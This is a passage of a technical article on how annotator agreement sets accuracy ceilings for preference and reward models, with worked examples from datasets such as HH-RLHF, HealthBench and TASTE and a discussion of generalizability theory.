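In real data, q varies from pair to pair. The ceiling is then the average of q, and the same agreement rate can go with different averages. Suppose that everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and that people split evenly on the other 74%. Two annotators agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 63% in total. But the best model also gets all of the first group and half of the second, so its ceiling is 63%, not 75.5%. These are the two extremes. Lopsided pairs raise average agreement more than they raise average q, so for a given agreement rate the ceiling is highest when every pair has the same q:

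a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

| Agreement between two annotators | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling is therefore at least the rate at which two people agree. A model's accuracy on new data can raise this lower bound. If a model reaches 70% on a large dataset with 63% agreement, the ceiling must be at least about 70%.

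Lowering the upper end of the range requires at least four annotators per pair, because a third adds no information. If each annotator chooses a given answer with probability q, two annotators agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q) and three all agree with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q), so the second figure can be calculated from the first. A fourth annotator adds a little information. With 63% agreement between two annotators, all four would choose the same answer on 33% of the pairs if q never varied, and on 35% if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous choices and coin flips. Distinguishing even these two extremes would take roughly 1,500 pairs with four labels each.

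The ceiling also depends on what counts as the correct answer, which so far has been one annotator's choice. If researchers instead test a model against the majority vote of three annotators, the ceiling rises to 85% in the dataset with a constant q of 75.5%, because the vote is less noisy than a single choice. It stays at 63% in the dataset of unanimous pairs and coin flips, because a vote among three people who choose at random is still random.

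Many forms also let annotators call a tie. With three or more options, the share of annotators choosing the most popular one is still at least the agreement rate, a. That share can't exceed √a, because its square is one of the terms that add up to a. The accuracy ceiling therefore lies between a and √a.

### Models that agree with people more than people do

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people agreed with one another and how often language models agreed with them on the same 300 pairs of Chinese chatbot answers. Three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers, judged the pairs, with ties allowed. The students agreed with one another on 77%, 79% and 80% of the pairs, an average of 78%. The language model DeepSeek V2.5 agreed with the three students on 80%, 90% and 82%, an average of 84%. Five other models averaged between 79% and 84%.

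An agreement rate of 78% with ties puts the ceiling between 78% and 89%, so all six models scored above the human figure without exceeding the ceiling. The 90% match with one student is slightly higher than 89%, but the ceiling applies to the average annotator, and people whose tastes are close to the majority's are easier to predict. The other two students agreed with this one more than with each other.

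Each person's choices contain a few misreadings and some personal tastes, so a disagreement between two people can come from the deviations of either. A model trained on many people's choices learns mainly what those choices have in common, because individual deviations differ and partly cancel. In the dataset where q is always 75.5%, a typical annotator sides with the majority on 75.5% of pairs, while a perfect model does so on all of them. Deviations that most annotators share don't cancel, so if most of them favour longer answers, the model learns to do the same.

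The models in *TaP* also agreed with each other on about 90% to 96% of pairs, more than any of the students did. Shared training data or shared biases could explain this high agreement, so six models that disagree with a person don't provide six independent judgments.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Jin and colleagues report that people usually agreed 60% to 75% of the time in early work on preference data, published between 2022 and 2024. If annotators had only two options, 60% agreement implies an accuracy ceiling between 60% and 72%, and 75% agreement implies one between 75% and 85%.

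Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, contains people's choices between chatbot answers, some made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students rejudge 720 of its pairs, with two students per pair. The students could choose A, B or no preference. The two students judging a pair gave the same response 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. In 22% of pairs, only one student had a preference, and in 19% they chose opposite answers.

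The agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are treated. The students answered "no preference" 20% of the time, which implies that both had a preference in about 69% of the pairs. They chose the same answer in about 72% of those pairs. The same data can therefore yield an agreement rate of 59% or 72%, so comparing datasets means little unless both treat ties the same way.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested the common belief that comparing two answers is more reliable than rating each one. The students rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher rating counted as preferred. Exact agreement fell to 54%, but kappa was almost unchanged at 0.38. Two ratings on a five-point scale are often equal, so ratings produce more ties and fewer outright conflicts. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably lowered agreement for both comparisons and ratings.

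For AI-generated video, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, found a clearer advantage for judging one item at a time. Five annotators agreed on 77% of judgments when they marked single videos as pass or fail, and on 55% when they compared two videos. The difference is smaller after correcting for chance agreement, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.35. These values imply that chance alone would produce 55% agreement on the pass-or-fail form and 30% on the comparison form. Chance agreement cannot be below 50% with two options, so the comparison form must have had more. Pass-or-fail labels also give a reward model less information, because they don't show which of two passing videos is better.

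Lian and colleagues cite an even lower figure from VideoScore, an earlier project in which people rated videos on a multi-level scale. In one of its trials, Fleiss' kappa was below 0.1, barely better than chance. They attribute this to unclear boundaries between levels, since one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. The choice of measure probably made the result look worse, because Fleiss' kappa treats any two different ratings as a complete disagreement, whether they are 3 and 4 or 1 and 4.

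Even when individuals agree very little, they can have a clear group preference that a model can learn. *TasteBench*, a benchmark from outside AI training, contains more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods. Panelists hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077), yet their average rankings had a split-half reliability of 0.825. Each food had about 100 evaluations, and if a single rating has a reliability of 0.077, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.89 for an average of 100. The best model predicted which of two foods the panel preferred 66.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median panelist. A model can therefore match a typical person on this task and still have a lot to learn about the group's preferences.

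The table compares the AI datasets. The ceilings are for predicting one annotator's response on the same form.

| Material | Annotators | Options | Agreement | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Computer science students | A, B or no preference | 59% | 59–77% |
| The same, if both had a preference | Computer science students | A or B | 72% | 72–83% |
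| Chinese chatbot answers (Jin and colleagues) | PhD students | A, B or tie | 78% | 78–89% |
| Pairs of AI videos (Lian and colleagues) | Five annotators | More than two | 55% | 55–74% |
| Single AI videos (Lian and colleagues) | Five annotators | Pass or fail | 77% | 77–87% |

The PhD students agreed more than the computer science students, but this may be because their pairs were easier to judge, not because they had more expertise. Jin and colleagues drew answers from 65 models, the largest of which had more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and deliberately picked dissimilar answers, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. The HH-RLHF answers came from a narrower set of early models, so more pairs were probably close in quality, which lowers agreement whoever judges them.

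A model that stops improving is weaker evidence of an accuracy ceiling than repeated human judgments are. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, found that its predictions of people's choices between AI answers stopped improving at about 66% accuracy. Using a language model that read both answers side by side changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model also had the rater's past reasoning. Sorting people into groups with different tastes didn't help, and neither did having a language model search for features that explain people's choices. An accuracy of 66% would be near the limit if two people agreed on 60% of these pairs, but well below it if they agreed on 80%.

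### When people repeat their own choices

The accuracy ceiling for an assistant that learns one user's tastes depends on how often that user makes the same choice twice. The formula is the same, with the repeat rate in place of the agreement rate. The formula assumes that the person's actual preferences are the only link between the two choices. Someone who remembers the first choice and sticks to it will look more consistent than they are.

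In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each of the 87 participants compared two answers, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Nobody else could say which answer a participant would rather receive, so it only made sense to measure whether participants agreed with their own earlier choices. In the three-day retest, they repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. The accuracy ceiling is therefore between 74% and 85% for strong preferences and between 59% and 71% for slight ones. These ranges may be a little low, because a switch from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change.

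The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. A general-purpose language model acting as judge scored 59.6%, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. The new model's accuracy seems close to the repeat rate of 74%, but it could still be 12 points below the ceiling. The repeat rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 46 choices. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made those choices.

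Dropping the slight preferences made the test less noisy but also easier. A user's everyday choices include many close ones, and the model would probably do worse on those. For each person, the researchers had also picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which personal facts made the most difference, so the repeat rates may not hold for ordinary pairs of answers.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, each student judged the same pairs twice, once by comparison and once by separate ratings. A student's two judgments agreed in 60% of cases, hardly more than the 59% for two different students who both made comparisons. The difference in kappa was somewhat larger, at 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for different students. Students reversed their preference in only 12% of cases. In most mismatches, they had a preference under one method but not the other.

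Changing the form also changed which pairs the students disagreed about. Two students who disagreed strongly about a pair on one form usually didn't on the other, and the sizes of the disagreements on the two forms correlated at only 0.2. Researchers who remove "ambiguous" pairs after one round of labelling may therefore be removing pairs that labellers would agree on if they used another form, and keeping pairs that they would disagree on.

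### Is 39% of HH-RLHF mislabelled?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 38.97% of HH-RLHF is noisy (125,334 of 321,600 samples). Their estimate for SHP, a dataset based on Reddit users' votes, is higher, at 47.77%. Their estimates for three other datasets are much lower: 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

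These figures come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels that a classifier finds implausible. In its usual form, the method has three steps:

1. Divide the data into parts, and train a classifier on all but one of them. The classifier then predicts the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives a prediction for every sample from a classifier that never saw its label.
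2. For each label, compute the average probability that the classifier gives it on samples that carry it.
3. Flag a sample if the classifier gives a different label a probability above that label's average.

The method can find real mistakes when the classifier is good. For example, if someone has labelled a picture of a cat "dog", a classifier trained on thousands of cat pictures will confidently and correctly predict "cat". But the number of labels flagged also depends on how much the classifier has learned. If labels are evenly balanced and the classifier has learned nothing, its predictions will differ from about half of them, however accurate the labels are. SHP's 48% is close to that, so the figure may reflect the classifier's performance more than the voters' reliability.

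A second problem is that Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge one answer at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two answers a person chose. Its training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples, so each sample is presumably a single answer labelled "chosen" or "rejected". That label depends on whether the other answer in the pair was better or worse, so a poor answer can be labelled "chosen" and a good one "rejected".

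Even if annotators never made mistakes, this could make about 25% of labels look wrong. Suppose the quality of the two answers varies independently. Then both answers are below average in a quarter of the pairs and above average in another quarter. A perfect judge of single answers, who predicts "chosen" for every answer above the average and "rejected" for the rest, would contradict one of the two labels in each of these pairs, which is 25% of all labels. Cleanlab would flag only the more confident contradictions, but a real classifier would add mistakes of its own. The contrast between datasets fits this explanation, because the three with low estimates contain scores or severity levels for single answers, which suit the method better.

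Agreement rates give a rough check on the 39%. If every label had an independent 39% chance of being wrong, two annotators would agree on 0.61² + 0.39² = 52% of pairs. That is below the usual 60% to 75% in early datasets, and below the 72% that Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached on pairs from HH-RLHF itself when both had a preference. Errors might instead cluster on hard pairs. If people chose at random on 78% of pairs and agreed on the rest, 39% of labels would be "wrong" and two annotators would agree on 61% of pairs. But a pair on which people split evenly has no majority answer, so neither choice can be counted as an error.

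The same arithmetic explains why high noise estimates look plausible. When agreement is 63% and the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%, between 24.5% and 37% of individual labels must differ from the majority's choice. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would disagree with all of these labels, which include mistakes, sincere minority choices, and guesses by people with no view.

Models can also be wrong about what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the language-model judge contradicted 40% of participants' strong preferences, while participants failed to repeat only 26% of them. Compared with participants, the judge much more often picked answers that used personal facts. If the researchers had treated these disagreements as evidence of human error, they would have discarded many real preferences, especially those of people who disliked such answers.

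A better test would be to mix flagged and unflagged pairs and show them to several new annotators, using the original form. If most of them chose the answer the dataset marks as rejected, the label would probably be a mistake. If they split evenly, the pair would be a close one.

### TASTE: agreement among experts

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, especially when no one can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then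 discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first the experts agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. That would put the accuracy ceiling between 53% and 62%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Baig and colleagues compared each expert's revised preferences with those of the two experts in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. They agreed on 49% of all preferences. Agreement rose to 68% only for the 65 of 353 preferences that experts held with strong confidence after the discussion.

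Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. The proposals in a pair could come from different research questions. This left 92 pairs, each with a single researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with those answers on an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

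The 77% figure probably understates agreement. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took the two scores from different people, and people use a five-point scale differently. After excluding ties, they could do this for 85 of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A model could score higher than 77%, since the formula allows a ceiling of up to 87% at that level of agreement. The ceiling could be higher still, because the formula assumes that both sides of the comparison are equally noisy. Here they aren't, because the correct answers had to pass a test of confidence and a two-point gap, but the scores used to check them did not. If the checking scores matched the majority 80% of the time, the correct answers would have to match it 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and a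 perfect model could then score 95%.

With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 50% to 70% around the 60% figure and about 68% to 86% around the human estimate. If all the pairs were independent, the 17-point gap would be statistically significant, with an interval from about 4 to 30 points. But the pairs use only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so one unusual proposal can affect ten results. If the data were equivalent to only 46 independent pairs, the interval for the gap would include zero.

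The ranking of models is even less certain. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from 41% to 60%. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately, which is some evidence that it was not just lucky.

Fable 5 seems to have done worse when both proposals answered the same research question. It chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If Baig and colleagues scored all the pairs in the same way, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Human raters and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models tended to do so anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage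 points. Collecting more labels would not correct this kind of error, because the models were judging something different from what the researchers judged.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents. A model that guesses will score below 50% about half the time. On 92 pairs, only a score under about 40% would be clear evidence that a model systematically prefers the proposals that researchers reject, and the lowest score was about 41%. A benchmark of this size could also easily miss a real difference of five or ten points between two models.

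A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few words of reasoning and could not search the web. Recordings of the discussions suggest that more time would remove some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% of cases that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

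## When people disagree, how much of it is error?

The researchers who scored AI safety proposals for *TASTE* disagreed partly because some had misread a proposal and partly because some gave more weight to novelty than their colleagues did. An agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement the same way, but a developer would want to average out the misreadings and might want to keep the differences of opinion. Telling them apart requires dividing the variance in ratings into more components than true score and error.

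### Dividing the variance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 and gave a full account in a 1972 book. It replaces the single error term of classical test theory with several, one for each source of error, such as the choice of rater or day. Suppose a group of people score the same chatbot answers on two days. The table lists the main sources of variation, with invented variances.

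| Source | What it covers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some answers get higher scores from everyone | 1.0 |
| Rater | Some people give higher scores to everything | 0.5 |
| Rater-by-item | One person likes a particular answer more than others do, and does so every time | 2.0 |
| Occasion | Everyone scores a little higher on one of the days | 0.1 |
| Residual | Whatever doesn't repeat, such as misreadings and passing moods | 1.0 |

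Whether a source of variance counts as error depends on what the ratings are for. If we want to rank the answers by how much people in general like them, only the item variance is signal. The rater and occasion effects add the same amount to every score one person gives on one day, so they don't change that person's ranking. The rater-by-item variance and the residual do change it, so they count as error, and one person's ratings have a reliability of 1/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.25.

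If we want to know how much this person likes each answer, the rater-by-item variance also counts as signal, and the reliability of the same ratings is (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Two people's scores would correlate at 0.25, and one person's scores on the two days at 0.75.

The two goals also call for different kinds of extra data. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for test-takers, tasks and graders. For answers that n_r raters each score on n_o occasions, it becomes

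reliability for shared opinion = Var(item) / (Var(item) + Var(rater-by-item)/n_r + Var(residual)/(n_r × n_o))

If nine people each rate once, the reliability is 1/(1 + 2/9 + 1/9) = 0.75. If one person rates nine times, it is 1/(1 + 2 + 1/9) = 0.32, and more ratings from that person could not raise it above 0.33. But those nine ratings measure that person's own view with a reliability of 0.96.

### What a second rating adds

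In most preference datasets, each person judges each item only once, so the rater-by-item variance can't be separated from the residual. The same limit applies to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. It has 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so its residual includes the most specific interaction.

Two groups of raters can therefore look identical in a dataset of single ratings and still be very different:

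| | Group with strong personal views | Group with passing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 1 | 1 |
| Rater-by-item variance | 2 | 0 |
| Residual variance | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation between two people | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between one person's two ratings | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling for a model that ignores who is rating | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling for a model that learns each rater's habits | 0.87 | 0.50 |

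The one exception is personal views that follow a pattern, such as a preference for short answers. These can show up across many items even without repeats, unlike a view about one particular answer.

In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the psychologists Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) asked 60 students to rate photographs of 200 faces from 1 to 7. Each student rated a single trait and then, without warning, rated all the faces again in a new order. For strangers' faces, a student's first and second ratings of masculinity or femininity correlated at 0.87, and different students' ratings correlated at 0.79, so the students shared nearly all of their stable judgments. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Kramer and colleagues estimate that only 45% of the stable variance in dominance ratings was shared and that the rest was private taste.

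Some students also rated how much each face resembled their own mother or father. Ratings of strangers' faces correlated at just 0.08 between students, but this isn't a sign of error, because the students had different parents. Averaging enough people would still produce a reliable score, as it did for the plant-based foods in *TasteBench*, but the score would measure how much a face resembles the students' parents on average, which no student was asked to judge.

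Estimates of how much taste is private depend on what people are rating. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites earlier work in which raters shared only about half of the stable variance in facial attractiveness ratings, although this share differed greatly depending on how varied the faces were. Kramer and colleagues estimated the shared portion at 69% for strangers' faces, possibly because their photographs covered a wider range of ages. Their students also gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so some of the variance counted as stable might not persist if they were retested a week later.

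Evaluations of AI rarely include such repeats. HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot answers to health questions, contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer meets a given criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) attribute 2.4% of the variance to how lenient each physician was and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 81.8% is a residual, which they interpret as physicians' reactions to particular cases plus momentary error.

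That interpretation overstates the disagreement. The analysis has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgments, so two who judged independently at that rate would disagree 35.4% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They disagreed about 22% of the time, which suggests, as a rough correction, that disagreement makes up about 62% of the variance (22/35.4).

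Nobody knows how much of that 62% is random error, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reexamined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, and gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. If physicians are anywhere near as inconsistent when judging chatbot answers, much of the disagreement is error.

Some disagreement also comes from incomplete or unclear cases. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a conversation lacked important details or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when medicine itself had no clear answer and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. They presumably filled the gaps with different assumptions, so supplying the missing details could make them agree more without changing anyone's medical opinions. The gain would probably be small, since distinguishing cases this way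 explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that expert disagreement about mental health reflects different clinical approaches, not measurement error. They wrote prompts involving risks such as suicide, self-harm, delusions and substance use, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. After a 90-minute joint training session, three certified psychiatrists separately rated all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer.

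| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Average ratings (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
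| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

A common guideline treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and all the single-rater figures are below that. Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, which were the subject of seven of the ten answers with the most disagreement. Ratings deviated from their average by 0.598 points for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the deviation was marginally higher for hallucinations, at 0.602.

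In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a cold answer might make a person close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

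Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that no expert holds. If psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist described the answer that way. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping each expert's ratings separate. Some reward models already predict the spread of opinion instead of its average.

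The claim that the disagreement about boundaries isn't random is convincing. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. C's explanation fits those scores, and C recalled being surprised at how few answers contained the reminder, though someone who had stopped paying attention might also score this way. In generalizability theory, this is mostly a rater effect. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is 0.82, while A's ratings and C's ratings each had a variance of about 0.5 or less. Having each psychiatrist rate each answer once is enough to establish a rater effect, because each average comes from 360 answers.

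The negative alpha largely reflects the same gap. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as disagreement worse than chance, with one rater scoring high where others scored low, but alpha can also become negative when raters consistently use different parts of the scale. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, their scores always differ by two points, whereas two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time. Alpha calculated from squared differences is then about −1, although the raters never disagree about which of two answers is better. The gap would matter much less if the psychiatrists chose between two answers instead of scoring each one.

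The gap could also come from the rubric. A score of 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment, but no score describes an answer that lacks a disclaimer and doesn't overstep. A and C may disagree about what an AI should say, or they may have dealt with the rubric's omission differently. Ghafouri and colleagues call the second possibility measurement non-invariance. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, so repeated ratings would not reveal the problem, though interviews might.

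The evidence is weaker for the other factors. The psychiatrists' average ratings for active listening are within 0.4 points of one another, so differences in leniency explain little of the 70% of the variance that they did not share. The remainder could reflect stable views about particular answers or momentary error. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, they can't assess how consistent any one rater was. A retest a few weeks later would help to distinguish stable views from error. If each psychiatrist's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8, most of the disagreement would be stable, but if they correlated at about 0.3, it would be mostly error.

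Ratings for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, which hints that each psychiatrist rated consistently. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, the ratings' average reliability would have to be at least 0.91, by the attenuation formula. But a psychiatrist who misreads an answer will probably misjudge both. The correlation makes careless marking of the form unlikely, but it doesn't rule out errors from misreading or passing moods.

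The interviews can't fill this gap, because people may explain their scores afterwards with principles that didn't produce them. Jafari and colleagues' account of C also conflicts with the rubric. They take C's high ratings for severity and likelihood of harm to mean that C saw the most danger, which they treat as part of a coherent, strict approach. But a 5 on the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least danger of the three and B saw the most.

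The study also had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the person. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. It shows that trained experts can apply different standards that persist over time, but we still don't know how much of their disagreement this explains.

### Answers without a settled preference

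Ghafouri and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that many recorded preferences correspond to no stable opinion. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. People often answer questions on which they have no view, because they want to cooperate or don't want to appear ignorant. When a survey adds "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers changes greatly. These answers, called non-attitudes, don't predict the person's behaviour or fit with their related opinions.

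A constructed preference, by contrast, responds to something real, but the person forms it on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose A over B and yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when told "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", though the two mean the same thing. An annotator might score a chatbot's answer highly after noticing that it is balanced, but score the same answer lower on a day when its evasiveness stands out.

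Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in training data. They examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator had scored the same reply from the same model twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Another gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

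These cases show that people sometimes reverse themselves on identical material, and that a dataset with one rating per item would have recorded either score as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the cases for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. They usually classed a case as a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another, and so put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in that category. Several of their examples pair a high score with exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If some annotators simply left the scale at its midpoint, those inconsistencies came from the design of the form rather than from the lack of an opinion.

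The analysis of PluriHarms includes consistent answers as well as inconsistent ones, so it can estimate how often annotators are inconsistent. It uses seven pairs of similar prompts and 100 annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, and an annotator's two harm ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

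The rate varied widely by subject: it was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests to bypass the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One annotator rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. But annotators rated the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second on average, and many of them may have seen a real difference in the wording that the researchers did not. Seven pairs are also too few to represent a whole dataset.

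Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random selection of that annotator's ratings. Someone who thinks that some privacy prompts are dangerous and others are harmless will look inconsistent by this measure, even if they would give every prompt the same rating a second time.

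Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted how many rated its harm above 50, to see how majorities changed. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, the majority changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Close majorities can change whenever the voters do, so these results need to be compared with those from a random half of the annotators, which the paper doesn't report. The 18.6% therefore doesn't estimate how many majority labels are wrong. The paper also leaves open whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

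Unstable choices can still be useful for training, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for random variation. If people pick A over B in 75% of contexts, the model puts A's score 1.1 points above B's. If half the choices come instead from people who have no view and pick at random, A wins 62.5% of the time and still leads, but by only 0.5 points.

This defence fails if people without a view don't choose at random. Suppose they favour longer answers and pick B, the longer one, 80% of the time. A then wins only (75% + 20%)/2 = 47.5% of choices, and the reward model learns to score B higher, although everyone with a preference leans towards A. To detect this, researchers have to repeat some comparisons with the order, wording or length changed. Repeating comparisons unchanged is a cheap start. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a $5,000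 budget.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A preference for length is most harmful when all annotators share it. Longer answers then get higher scores from everyone, every time, so the preference becomes part of the item variance. Every reliability coefficient would include it in the true score.

Suppose annotators compare short, correct answers with long answers that each contain a factual error few people notice. If 90% of annotators choose the long answer, two annotators agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is more than in most preference datasets. A reward model that always predicts the long answer matches 90% of the labels, the highest accuracy possible, but prefers the incorrect answer every time. Adding annotators would make a majority vote for the incorrect answer more likely.

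According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, real reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. The paper attributes this to annotators' gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match what that person values. In a test on a task where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factuality.

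Such an adjustment needs information about what annotators know, which their choices alone can't provide. Specialists could check the facts in a sample of answers. Researchers could also show annotators two versions of an answer that differ only in padding. A consistent preference for the longer version would reveal a bias toward length.

Efforts to raise agreement can make labels less valid. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who focused on getting coders to agree about television violence. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series.

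Kraus and Kroll suggest treating disagreement as error when a task has one observable answer, such as the number of words in a document. When people must draw on their own beliefs, as in judging whether a remark is sexist, they suggest keeping the disagreement in the data. They add that these judgments contain mistakes too, so you can't tell from the type of task how much of the disagreement is error. For concepts such as violence, they advise against exhaustive definitions and would let annotators rely on their own understanding of the word, even if they then agree less.

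## Does noise limit what a model can learn, or only how fast it learns?

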